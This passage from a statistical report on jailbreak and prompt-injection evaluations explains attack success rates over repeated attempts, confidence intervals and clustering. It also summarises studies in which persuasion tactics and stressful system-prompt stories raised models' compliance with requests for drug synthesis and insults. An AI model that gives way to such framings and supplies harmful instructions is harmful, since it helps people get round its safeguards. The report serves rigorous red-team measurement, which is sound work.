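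Such forecasts depend heavily on requests that never succeeded in the small test. Five failures in a row look the same whether p is 0.001 or exactly 0, but over 1,000 attempts a request with p = 0.001 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, while a request with p = 0 has none. The fitted curve therefore relies on an assumption about the value of p for these requests.

### A hundred copies of one attempt

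All these calculations require attempts that differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that they accidentally broke this rule. They were testing attacks with 100 attempts per request, but one attack turned each request into a fixed text, and the target model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. That attack's 100 attempts per request were therefore copies of a single attempt, apart from small differences caused by the server's batching. Reading the stored responses would not have revealed the problem, because every response was genuine.

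They raised the temperature to 1.0 for all attacks and reran the whole experiment. They also recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In the repaired experiment, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio is a reason to look closer but does not prove an error, because a filter that blocks a request returns the same standard refusal each time. A high ratio does not prove success either, because responses can differ in wording and still all get the same verdict, as DeepSeek-V3's did in the repeated runs by Zhou and colleagues.

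An evaluator who sends the same emotional plea ten times at temperature 0 measures roughly a one-shot success rate, even if they report it as an any-of-10 rate. If they ran the neutral prompts at temperature 1, the two any-of-10 rates would not be comparable.

With attempts that do differ, there is no need for a separate experiment for each k. If b of M stored runs of a request succeeded, the chance that a random set of k of them contains a success is

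1 − C(M − b, k) ÷ C(M, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 10 runs, the any-of-5 estimate is 78%. Putting the observed 20% straight into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 67%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The matching estimate for all-of-k is C(b, k) ÷ C(M, k). An evaluator who stops at the first success never observes two successes on the same request and can't use the second formula.

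Zhang and colleagues also report a real case that resembles models A and B, from a comparison of two defences for the model Gemma-2-9B. One, which asks the model to assess each request before responding, stopped 99.8% of single attempts. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%, so it let through about twenty times as many attacks. But when each request was tried 100 times, the first defence failed at least once on 12 of 100 requests and the classifier on 10.

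The first defence failed about 20 times in 10,000 attempts, with the failures spread over 12 requests. The classifier failed about 440 times, but its failures were concentrated on 10 requests that got through almost half the time. Because of this concentration, the twentyfold difference in failures disappears when we count the requests that got through at least once. The gap between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the defences for a persistent attacker.

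An any-of-k count can also mark a request as broken on the strength of one weak success. In the same study, an attack on a defended Llama-3.1-8B broke 67 of 100 requests within 100 attempts, but only 24 of them drew any response with specific, usable detail. Evaluators can limit this problem by reporting a second rate with a stricter criterion for success.

### Rates by number of attempts in company reports

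Some developers now publish success rates for several values of k, mainly for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI agent to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
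| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the absolute rates change with k. A company that expects an agent to read many hostile emails would therefore learn little from the first column alone.

Reporting success rates at several values of k also shows how much a model's vulnerability varies between cases. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an earlier Gray Swan test of that model found success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success in every case, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The shortfall at a hundred attempts shows that some cases are much harder to break than others.

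The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a test where the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th.

Companies differ in how they report repeated attempts. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found attack success rates for up to 200 attempts in Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8, a single score in OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, and no figures for repeated attempts from Google or Meta.

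Even Anthropic reports less detail for tests with openly harmful requests, which are closer to emotional framing. For the Fable 5.1 system card, it ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each and reported only an average refusal rate of 90.3%. The model therefore did not refuse in 9.7% of runs. If the same six requests got through every time, the any-of-10 rate (the share of requests that get through at least once in ten runs) would also be about 10%. If every request had the same chance of getting through, it would be about 64%. Anthropic could calculate the actual rate from its existing runs and report it in one more column of the table.

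## Putting a confidence interval around a rate

Four successes in 100 requests and 400 in 10,000 both give an ASR of 4%. The true rate could easily be 2% or 9% in the first case, while in the second it is almost certainly between 3.5% and 4.5%. A confidence interval shows this difference, provided its formula matches how the evaluator collected the responses.

### One run per request

Suppose an evaluator sends n requests once each and the judge counts s successes. The estimated rate is p̂ = s ÷ n, and its standard error is

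√[p̂ × (1 − p̂) ÷ n]

The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of p̂. For 4 successes in 100, the standard error is about 2 percentage points and the interval runs from 0.2% to 7.8%.

This formula fails at low rates, which are common in tests of well-defended models. With 1 success in 100, the interval starts at −1%, an impossible rate. With no successes, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 100 refusals don't prove that the model never complies. The formula fails because it calculates the standard error from the estimated rate. If a sample has too few successes by chance, both the rate and the standard error will be too low.

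The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. His method goes through the possible true rates and keeps each rate p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. Solving for the two ends gives

[p̂ + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n), where z = 1.96

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. It excludes a rate p if a result at least as high as the observed one, or one at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time at that rate. The chance of seeing no successes in 100 attempts is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 2.5% when p is 3.6%. A model that refused all 100 requests might therefore still comply with about one request in 28.

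| Successes | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 of 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 4 of 100 | 0.2% to 7.8% | 1.6% to 9.8% | 1.1% to 9.9% |
| 7 of 100 | 2.0% to 12.0% | 3.4% to 13.7% | 2.9% to 13.9% |
| 75 of 150 | 42.0% to 58.0% | 42.1% to 57.9% | 41.7% to 58.3% |

Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true value. If the true rate is 1% and each test has 100 requests, about 37% of tests will have no successes. The textbook interval misses the true rate in all of these, so its coverage is only 63%. Wilson's interval has 92% coverage and Clopper–Pearson's has 98%.

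Wilson intervals have average coverage close to 95%, though coverage is lower at some true rates and higher at others. Clopper–Pearson intervals have at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, but they are usually wider than necessary. Wilson is a good default for reporting a rate, while Clopper–Pearson's guarantee makes it the safer choice for claiming that a rate is below some limit.

The three methods almost agree at rates near 50%, where the main limitation is the number of requests. Beyer and colleagues use the example in the last row of the table, 75 successes in 150 requests, to show how little a safety test of a common size can establish. The true rate could be anywhere from 41.7% to 58.3%. At an observed rate of 5%, Wilson's interval narrows from 1.4–16.5% with 40 requests to 2.2–11.2% with 100 and 3.4–7.3% with 500.

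Beyer and colleagues also found that key results of a 2024 safety-training paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive on public datasets alone. They propose that each new dataset include a small, fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. Researchers often choose their own subsets and document the choice poorly, which makes their results hard to compare or combine.

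### When the textbook formula is good enough

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. The number of observations needed depends on the data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested the interval on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so they could check whether each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

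The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all possible rates. Attack success rates are often near zero, where the shortfall is much larger, as the 63% above shows.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian version starts by treating all rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. After s successes in n requests, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 0 successes in 100 requests, the upper limit is again about 3.6%.

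The main objection to the alternatives is that CLT-based intervals are usually adequate if an evaluation is large enough. Miller recommends CLT-based standard errors for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that these work when their assumptions hold, but point out that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large datasets. Their argument is strong for a plain ASR, since Wilson's interval takes one line of code.

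Adding requests also helps less when successes are very rare. With 1,000 requests and a true rate of 0.1%, 37% of tests have no successes, and the textbook interval fails as often as it does with 100 requests and a rate of 1%. A common rule of thumb is to use the textbook interval only when a test has at least ten successes and ten failures.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and also recommends Wilson's interval for a single success rate. He disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to compare two models on the same items. For these comparisons, an older, simpler formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method and ran much faster.

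### Repeated runs of the same requests

If the evaluator runs each of n requests K times and averages all the results, Miller's formula from the start of the report gives the squared standard error:

(variance of p across requests) ÷ n + (mean variance within a request) ÷ (n × K)

The variance within a request is p × (1 − p).

A test might have 100 requests, with a mean success probability of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20 across requests. This pattern is plausible for a safety test, where most requests almost never succeed and a few often do. The variance across requests is 0.20² = 0.04, and the mean variance within a request is 0.10 − 0.10² − 0.20² = 0.05.

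| Runs per request (K) | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 200 | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| No limit | No limit | 2.0 points |

With one run per request, the two terms add up to 0.09 ÷ 100, which is what the binomial formula gives for a rate of 10%. An interval computed from single runs therefore already includes the randomness of sampling responses. Beyer and colleagues suggest that this randomness would widen their interval for 75 of 150, but it would not if each request had one run.

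The correct interval for the fourth row runs from 5.8% to 14.2%. The easiest mistake to make is to treat the row's 1,000 responses as independent observations. The binomial formula then gives a standard error of 0.95 points and an interval from 8.1% to 11.9%. In repeated tests of this kind, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate only about 62% of the time.

To calculate the standard error correctly, the evaluator averages the runs of each request, which gives 100 numbers between 0 and 1, then divides the standard deviation of those numbers by √100. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the two variances separately.

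If the evaluator wants only the rate on these exact 100 requests, the first term disappears because the requests are fixed, and the standard error is √(0.05 ÷ 1,000), or 0.7 points. The figure of 0.95 points is therefore too small for a claim about similar requests and too large for a claim about this list. NIST likewise found that the simple formula gives unnecessarily wide intervals for accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

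Researchers often publish error bars that apply only to the fixed list of questions, without telling readers this. For example, an evaluator might run a whole test ten times and report the spread of the ten scores. Wang points out that this spread leaves out the variation from the choice of questions.

The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents, reports intervals that reflect only reruns of the same tasks. These intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. When Messing added the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from the software that connects a model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 also resamples only the attempts at each problem, which the company notes "can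 lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

### Adding the wordings

For a claim about pleading in general, the choice of wordings adds a third term to the squared standard error:

(variance between wordings) ÷ W

W is the number of wordings, and K is now the total number of runs per request, split equally among them. If the wordings' true average rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, their variance is 0.03² = 0.0009. The table continues the same example with K = 10.

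| Wordings | Runs per request in each wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.7 points |
| 2 | 5 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1 | 2.3 points |

Every row uses 1,000 responses. With one wording, two thirds of the squared standard error comes from the choice of that wording. With ten wordings, running each combination ten times instead of once would take 10,000 responses and lower the standard error only from 2.3 points to 2.2.

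This formula assumes a crossed design, in which every request appears in every wording. It also assumes that the wordings are a random sample of the texts the claim covers. Ten pleas by a single writer are not such a sample, so the measured variance between them will probably be too small, and no formula can correct for that.

The formula also leaves out the interaction between requests and wordings, which Messing's fuller version includes. The omission has little effect on the standard error of the average rate. An interaction with a standard deviation of 10 points would raise it from 3.7 to about 3.8 points with one wording and would barely change it with ten.

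Benchmarks for AI agents have the same kind of limit. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) studied nine benchmarks that had each tested models with only two or three scaffolds. On a 0-to-1 scale of how reliably a benchmark ranks models, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the score by at most 0.097, because the results depended so much on which scaffolds the benchmark had used. Scaffolds in these benchmarks play the same role as wordings in a test of pleading.

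### Clustered standard errors

Real tests often don't meet the assumptions of the formulas above. For example, server errors may leave some requests with fewer runs than others. Clustered standard errors handle this without separate estimates of each variance. Social scientists developed the method, and Miller's 2024 paper introduced it to language model evaluation.

A cluster is a group of related results, such as all runs of one request. The evaluator subtracts the overall mean from every result, adds up these differences within each cluster, and squares each cluster's total. With N results in all,

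clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared cluster totals) ÷ N

Suppose the overall rate is 10% and one request succeeds in all ten of its runs, so each run differs from the mean by 0.9. The clustered formula adds these differences and then squares the total, which gives 81. The ordinary formula, which treats the runs as independent, squares each difference first and gets a sum of only 8.1. The clustered standard error is therefore larger than the ordinary one when runs of the same request tend to have the same result. If the runs of a request are unrelated, positive and negative differences tend to cancel within each cluster, and the two standard errors are about the same.

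For clusters of equal size, survey researchers use a shortcut called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (K − 1) × ρ

The quantity ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. In the example with 100 requests and one wording, ρ is 0.04 ÷ 0.09, or 0.44, so ten runs per request give a design effect of 5. The 1,000 responses contain as much information about the average rate as 200 independent ones. Multiplying the incorrect standard error of 0.95 points by √5 gives the correct value of 2.1 points.

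Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one (1.34 against 0.44). The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which includes each mathematics problem in several languages, and only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller recommends that evaluators report the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

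Harmful requests can form clusters too. According to Beyer and colleagues, AdvBench consists mainly of prompts with a highly repetitive structure. If a dataset contains twenty near-copies of a request for bomb instructions, the evaluator should put them in one cluster, because the dataset has fewer independent requests than prompts.

Clustering by request still doesn't account for variation between wordings. To include both, an evaluator can calculate the squared standard error three times, clustering by request, by wording, and by each combination of the two. Adding the first two figures and subtracting the third gives the combined squared standard error. Without the subtraction, the noise between runs would be counted twice, because the first two figures both include it.

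The method needs a reasonable number of clusters of each kind. With only one wording, all results belong to the same cluster and their differences from the mean add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is zero. With two wordings, the formula captures on average only half of the variance between them, and with three only two thirds.

Multiplying the squared standard error by W ÷ (W − 1) corrects this average shortfall. But an estimate based on a few wordings is still uncertain, so the interval also needs a larger multiplier than 1.96. If wordings were the only source of error, the correct multiplier would be 2.26 for ten wordings, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two. Two wordings can show that pleas differ, but the interval they give for pleading in general is so wide that it is nearly useless.

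Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces a cluster of variants with different details. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary interval was about as wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

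Resampling whole templates, a method related to clustered standard errors, raised coverage for ten templates to 85%. In a second test, Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The same method had 53% coverage when the tasks came from two software projects and 0% when they came from one.

Qiu estimated ρ from separate pilot data and multiplied the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics problems and to about 95% on the programming tasks, even with a single project. An evaluator who can test only one plea could likewise take the variance between wordings from an earlier study with many pleas, as long as the models and requests are similar.

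This correction worked less well for any-of-k rates. With ten templates, coverage was only 76% for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. If each request uses the same wording and has exactly k attempts, an evaluator can avoid the problem by scoring each request as a single success or failure and using Wilson's interval. The sample size is then the number of requests, not the number of attempts.

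### Resampling requests and wordings

The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by simulation rather than with a formula. The evaluator draws 100 requests at random from the 100 in the test, with replacement, so some requests appear more than once and others not at all. Every time a request is drawn, the evaluator includes all its runs. The evaluator then recalculates the ASR, repeats the process several thousand times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

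The bootstrap is most useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as the ratio of two rates or an any-of-k rate estimated from more than k runs. Miller considers it unnecessary for a simple average. Arawjo found bootstrap intervals too narrow in nearly all his simulations with fewer than 100 items, and strongly advises against them at that size. Like the textbook formula, the bootstrap also gives an interval from 0% to 0% when a test has no successes, because every resample has none either.

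For a crossed design, *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) resamples requests and wordings separately and keeps every combination of the two. If a request is drawn twice and a wording three times, the results for that combination count six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates this with participants and test items. Resampling individual responses instead would break up the groups and give a far too narrow interval.

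The pigeonhole bootstrap is only approximate. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for crossed data. In a balanced design with many requests and wordings, the pigeonhole bootstrap roughly triples the variance contributed by noise in individual request-wording combinations. In the example with ten wordings, that alone would raise the standard error from 2.3 to about 2.5 points, making the confidence interval slightly conservative.

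A bootstrap that resamples wordings gives too narrow an interval when the test has few of them. It can only draw copies of the wordings in the test, so it misses a third of the variance between wordings if there are three, half if there are two, and all of it if there is one. Drawing more resamples does not recover the missing variance.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model describes how the success probabilities arise and estimates all the sources of variation together. A simple version for a test of pleading is

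log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = μ + (effect of the request) + (effect of the wording)

The left side is the log-odds of success, and the constant μ sets its overall level. The model treats the request effects as random draws from one bell curve and the wording effects as random draws from another. The software estimates the width of each curve.

In this model, wordings act on the odds, so they mainly affect borderline requests. This is more realistic than adding 3 points to every request. The model can also handle incomplete designs, in which each request appears with only some of the pleas.

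*TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark based on medical decisions in mass-casualty events, had each language model answer every question nine times, under combinations of three prompts and three styles of syntax. Its analysis included random effects for questions and for syntax. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gave each prompt a random effect, which accounts for repeated runs but not for the choice of wordings.

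NIST found that mixed-effects models gave narrower intervals than simple averages in an analysis of 22 language models. But mixed-effects models rely on more assumptions, including that differences between requests follow a bell curve. That assumption fits the data poorly if a few requests always succeed and the rest never do.

Converting μ directly into a percentage can understate the ASR, because it gives the success probability of the median request rather than the average over all requests. If μ is −4 and the request effects have a standard deviation of 2.5, the median request has a success probability of 1.8%, but the average is close to 10% because a minority of requests succeed far more often.

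Testing only a few wordings can also make the interval too narrow. In the running example, suppose an evaluator tests three wordings, with one run of each request per wording. The true standard deviation between wordings is 3 points, but the software has roughly a 30% chance of estimating it as zero, compared with about 5% for ten wordings. If the estimate is zero, the interval will be about as narrow as if all pleas worked equally well.

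A Bayesian version avoids estimates of exactly zero by starting from a prior, a range of plausible values for each source of variation. Hardy and colleagues chose this approach because their data had few scaffolds. But with two or three wordings, the width of the interval depends heavily on the prior, so the evaluator should report how the result changes under a different prior. It may be better to leave the wordings out of the random effects, report a separate rate for each, and limit the claim to those wordings.

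Bowyer and colleagues also favour Bayesian models for small clustered tests. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that accounted for clustering had the right coverage at every sample size, and clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. The comparison is somewhat tilted towards their method, because they generated the data from the model it assumes.

### Software and judge errors

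Two free Python packages from 2026 calculate many of these intervals from a spreadsheet of results. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals for independent results and a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters for repeated runs. Arawjo's evalstats chooses a method automatically and gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. It also has versions of Wilson's interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo has not yet published tests of them. The R package lme4, which both Messing and *TRIAGE* used, can fit the mixed-effects models for requests and wordings together.

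None of the intervals so far allows for a judge that is consistently too lenient or too strict. Evalstats can correct for this with a method called prediction-powered inference, which combines many automated verdicts with a smaller number of human ones:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate on the responses that people checked)

Suppose the judge marks 10% of 1,000 responses to different requests as successes. Human reviewers then check another 100 responses, chosen at random. The judge marks 10 of these as successes, but the reviewers accept only 7 of them and find no others. The corrected success rate is 10% − 3%, or 7%.

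The correction adds uncertainty because it is estimated from 100 human verdicts. The standard error rises from 0.95 points for the judge's verdicts alone to about 2.0. That is still smaller than the 2.6 points from the human verdicts alone, so the automated verdicts are useful even though the judge is biased.

The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with human reviewers. In Arawjo's simulations, better agreement on yes-or-no verdicts reduced false findings but did not eliminate them. The reviewers must check a random sample of the verdicts, because checking only suspicious responses would make the correction misleading. Evalstats needs at least 50 judged items and 15 human labels for this method, and cannot yet combine it with repeated runs.

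## Is the effect of an emotional framing larger than the noise?

The effect of an emotional framing is estimated by comparing two attack success rates, so the estimate includes noise from both. Evaluators can remove much of that noise by testing each request in both an emotional and a neutral version. The choice of wording still adds error, as it does for a single rate.

### What pairing removes

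If an evaluator tests pleading on one set of 100 requests and neutral wording on another, the first set may happen to contain more requests that the model readily answers. If both wordings are tested on the same 100 requests, an easy request raises both rates and hardly changes the difference between them.

To use this, the evaluator subtracts each request's neutral success rate from its emotional one and averages the results. With N requests, K runs of each version and W pleas that share the emotional runs equally, the squared standard error of the average is roughly

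(variance across requests of the true difference) ÷ N + (run variance of both versions) ÷ (N × K) + (variance between pleas) ÷ W

Take the earlier example of 100 requests with a mean success probability of 10% and a standard deviation of 20 points across requests. Suppose that a request's emotional and neutral probabilities correlate at 0.9. For one particular plea, the standard errors are:

| Design | Standard error of the effect |
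|---|---|
| Different requests for each version, 1 run each | 4.2 points |
| Same requests, 1 run each | 3.3 points |
| Different requests, 10 runs each | 3.0 points |
| Same requests, 10 runs each | 1.3 points |

Pairing helps only a little with single runs, because most of the noise then comes from random sampling, which the two versions do not share. With ten runs, pairing cuts the standard error by more than half.

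For a claim about pleading in general, the last term of the formula must be included again. If pleas differ from one another with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 1.3 points in the bottom row rise to 3.3 when one plea is tested and to 1.6 when ten are.

Comparing each emotional plea with a neutral account of the same story removes some of the variance due to wording, because the story affects both versions in much the same way.

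If each request is run once with the plea and once neutrally, an evaluator can test the difference with the exact form of McNemar's test, which uses only the requests whose two results disagree. Suppose that 12 requests succeed only with the plea and 4 succeed only when asked neutrally. If the plea had no effect, each of those 16 requests would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. A convincing result would apply only to that one plea.

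To test a claim about many wordings, the evaluator calculates one effect for each plea and its neutral counterpart, then treats those effects as the sample. This usually gives a much wider interval, as a large experiment on persuasion shows.

### Seven pairs of prompts and 126,000 conversations

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated substances. All three models had reasoning switched on. They tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran every combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times.

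Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table gives the rates for each principle and the difference between the two prompts in one published example.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt changes | Control | Persuasion | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, not a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
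| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has put more effort into a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | The system is about to restart | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | Other students ask about the same thing | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A sister asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Only some of these principles are emotional. Liking, scarcity and unity come closest to the affection and urgency in emotional framing, while authority and social proof do not depend on feeling.

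The 95% interval for the 16-point lift is roughly ±10 points. The 126,000 conversations are repeated runs of 14 prompt texts with six substances filled in, so they are not independent, and the sample is the seven lifts instead. Those lifts have a mean of 15.7, a standard deviation of 10.7 and a standard error of 4.1 points, and the multiplier for seven observations is 2.45. Treating every conversation as independent would wrongly narrow the interval to about ±0.5 points.

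The narrow interval describes how these 14 texts perform on these models and substances, while the wide one describes what to expect from other tactics with one text each. An interval for Cialdini's seven principles alone should be between the two in width, because part of the spread comes from real differences between the principles. With only one pair of texts per principle, it is impossible to separate those differences from the effect of wording.

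The rates for the control prompts span 38 points, more than twice the average lift. Matching each persuasive prompt to its own control removes much of this variation. Ignoring the matching would raise the standard error from 4.1 points to about 10.6, which is too large to detect a 16-point effect reliably.

Persuasion passes the harder test because all seven lifts are positive. If each were equally likely to go up or down, all seven would move in the same direction only once in 64 times. Meincke and colleagues also report a positive lift in all 21 combinations of model and principle, 19 of them statistically significant. But those combinations reuse the same seven pairs of texts, so they are better evidence of how widely the effect holds across models than of how well it holds across wordings.

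The same calculation gives a much weaker result for the three principles closest to emotion. Their lifts of 7, 9 and 22 points give an interval of 13 ± 20. These particular texts almost certainly raised compliance, but three texts are too few to show how well affection or urgency works in general.

The interval of 16 ± 10 also treats the texts as a random sample, which they were not. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and Shapiro say that "compliance rates plummet" when newer models detect a persuasion tactic. The researchers therefore wrote subtler prompts, such as one that hid the time to a scheduled restart in a long list of dull details. The 16 points are therefore what a persuader can achieve after some adjustment of the prompts, and cruder versions of the same tactics might have lowered compliance.

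Dolan also reports that the 35.3% and 51.3% rates include any compliance "in some capacity", even answers that name chemicals but leave out quantities or temperatures. The rise in complete instructions could be smaller or larger than the rise in these rates.

### When more requests shrank the effect

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment by the same group, tested the seven persuasion principles on GPT-4o mini with two requests, one for an insult and one for help with making a drug. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Treating the conversations as independent gives a lift of 39 ± 1 points, but this interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of requests.

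The researchers then tried three more insults and two more drugs. In that pool of 70,000 conversations, the average lift was 28 points, far outside the earlier interval. The first estimate was precise for the two requests it covered, but the lift was different for the others.

The effect of each framing differed even between the original two requests, the insult and the drug request. Citing a famous AI developer raised compliance from 32% to 72% for the insult and from 5% to 95% for the drug request. Praise raised compliance from 28% to 50% for the insult but had no effect on the drug request, because the model already complied with the control prompt 99.9% of the time.

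Meincke and colleagues add on their project page that other ways of expressing authority, scarcity and the other principles gave varied results. The 2026 experiment had the same kind of variation. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that replacing the stranger with a sister raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one steroid. With 500 conversations per prompt, the error on that 60-point increase is about ±5 points. The same change raised compliance by an average of 22 points across all models and substances.

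### Stressful stories before harmful requests

In *FreakOut-LLM*, Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a framing closer to pure emotion. They put a short text in the system prompt and then sent each of the 520 AdvBench requests as the user's message. Five texts described stressful events: an ambush, a desert patrol, a hurricane, a home invasion and a highway collision. Six were relaxing, and two were neutral, one about a two-chamber legislature and the other giving vacuum-cleaner instructions. Ten models answered at temperature 0.7, and a classifier judged each response without seeing the added text.

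| Short system prompt | Responses | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 94 | 1.81% |
| Neutral | 10,400 | 164 | 1.58% |
| Relaxing | 31,200 | 501 | 1.61% |
| Stressful | 26,000 | 679 | 2.61% |

Stress raised the ASR by 1.03 points over the neutral texts, which the researchers describe as a 65% relative increase. Treating every response as independent gives an interval of about ±0.3 points, but the relevant sample for a claim about stress is five stressful texts and two neutral ones.

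The paper lists the rate for each story on the five open-weight models, which allows a test that uses the stories as the sample. The rates for the short versions, in per cent, were:

| Type of story | ASR for each story |
|---|---|
| Stressful | 3.23, 3.69, 3.77, 4.12, 4.19 |
| Neutral | 2.35, 2.54 |
| Relaxing | 1.96, 2.19, 2.35, 2.62, 2.62, 2.73 |

Each of the five stressful stories had a higher rate than all eight others. There are 1,287 ways to choose five stories out of 13, so if stress made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 1,287. The stressful stories averaged 1.4 points higher than the other eight, with an interval of about ±0.4 based on the 13 stories.

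The relaxing stories are essential to this test because, with only five stressful and two neutral texts, even perfect separation would happen by chance once in 21 times. They are also better controls than the neutral texts in one respect, since they are first-person narratives like the stressful texts. Their rates are about the same as the neutral ones, so a vivid personal story does not seem to be enough to raise the ASR.

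Nine of the stories also had longer versions, and the pattern is slightly weaker among these. The stressful story had the higher rate in 19 of the 20 possible comparisons between a long stressful story and a long relaxing one. The exception was the long military story, which had a rate of 2.85%, compared with 3.04% for one of the long relaxing stories. The longer versions are expansions of the same stories, so they add little independent evidence.

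Unlike the persuasion prompts, the stressful stories all had similar effects. Each rate in the table comes from 2,600 responses, which would give a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 points if the responses were independent. The rates within each group vary by about that much, so there is no sign that one stressful story works better than another. That makes it more plausible that another story of the same kind would have a similar effect.

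It is less clear whether emotion is the cause. All five stories are about danger, and two are about combat, so the subject may matter as well as the emotion. Testing an unemotional report of the same hurricane or collision would help separate the two.

Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that the models' measured psychological state predicts the ASR. After each story, they calculated how much probability the open-weight models gave to answers on questionnaires for anxiety, depression and stress. Across 22 long and short texts, each of the five scores had an absolute correlation of at least 0.70 with the ASR.

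Most of that correlation reflects the gap between the stressful stories and the rest. Among the ten stressful stories, the correlation between the anxiety score and the ASR is about −0.3. The long military story had the highest anxiety score of all the texts and the lowest ASR of the ten. Ten stories are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they provide no evidence that a more distressing story has a greater effect.

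The stress effect therefore still holds in a test that counts stories instead of responses, but it varied between models and was only about one extra success per 100 requests. The stressful text was in the system prompt, so a frightened user's own message might have a different effect.

### Emotion added to a push

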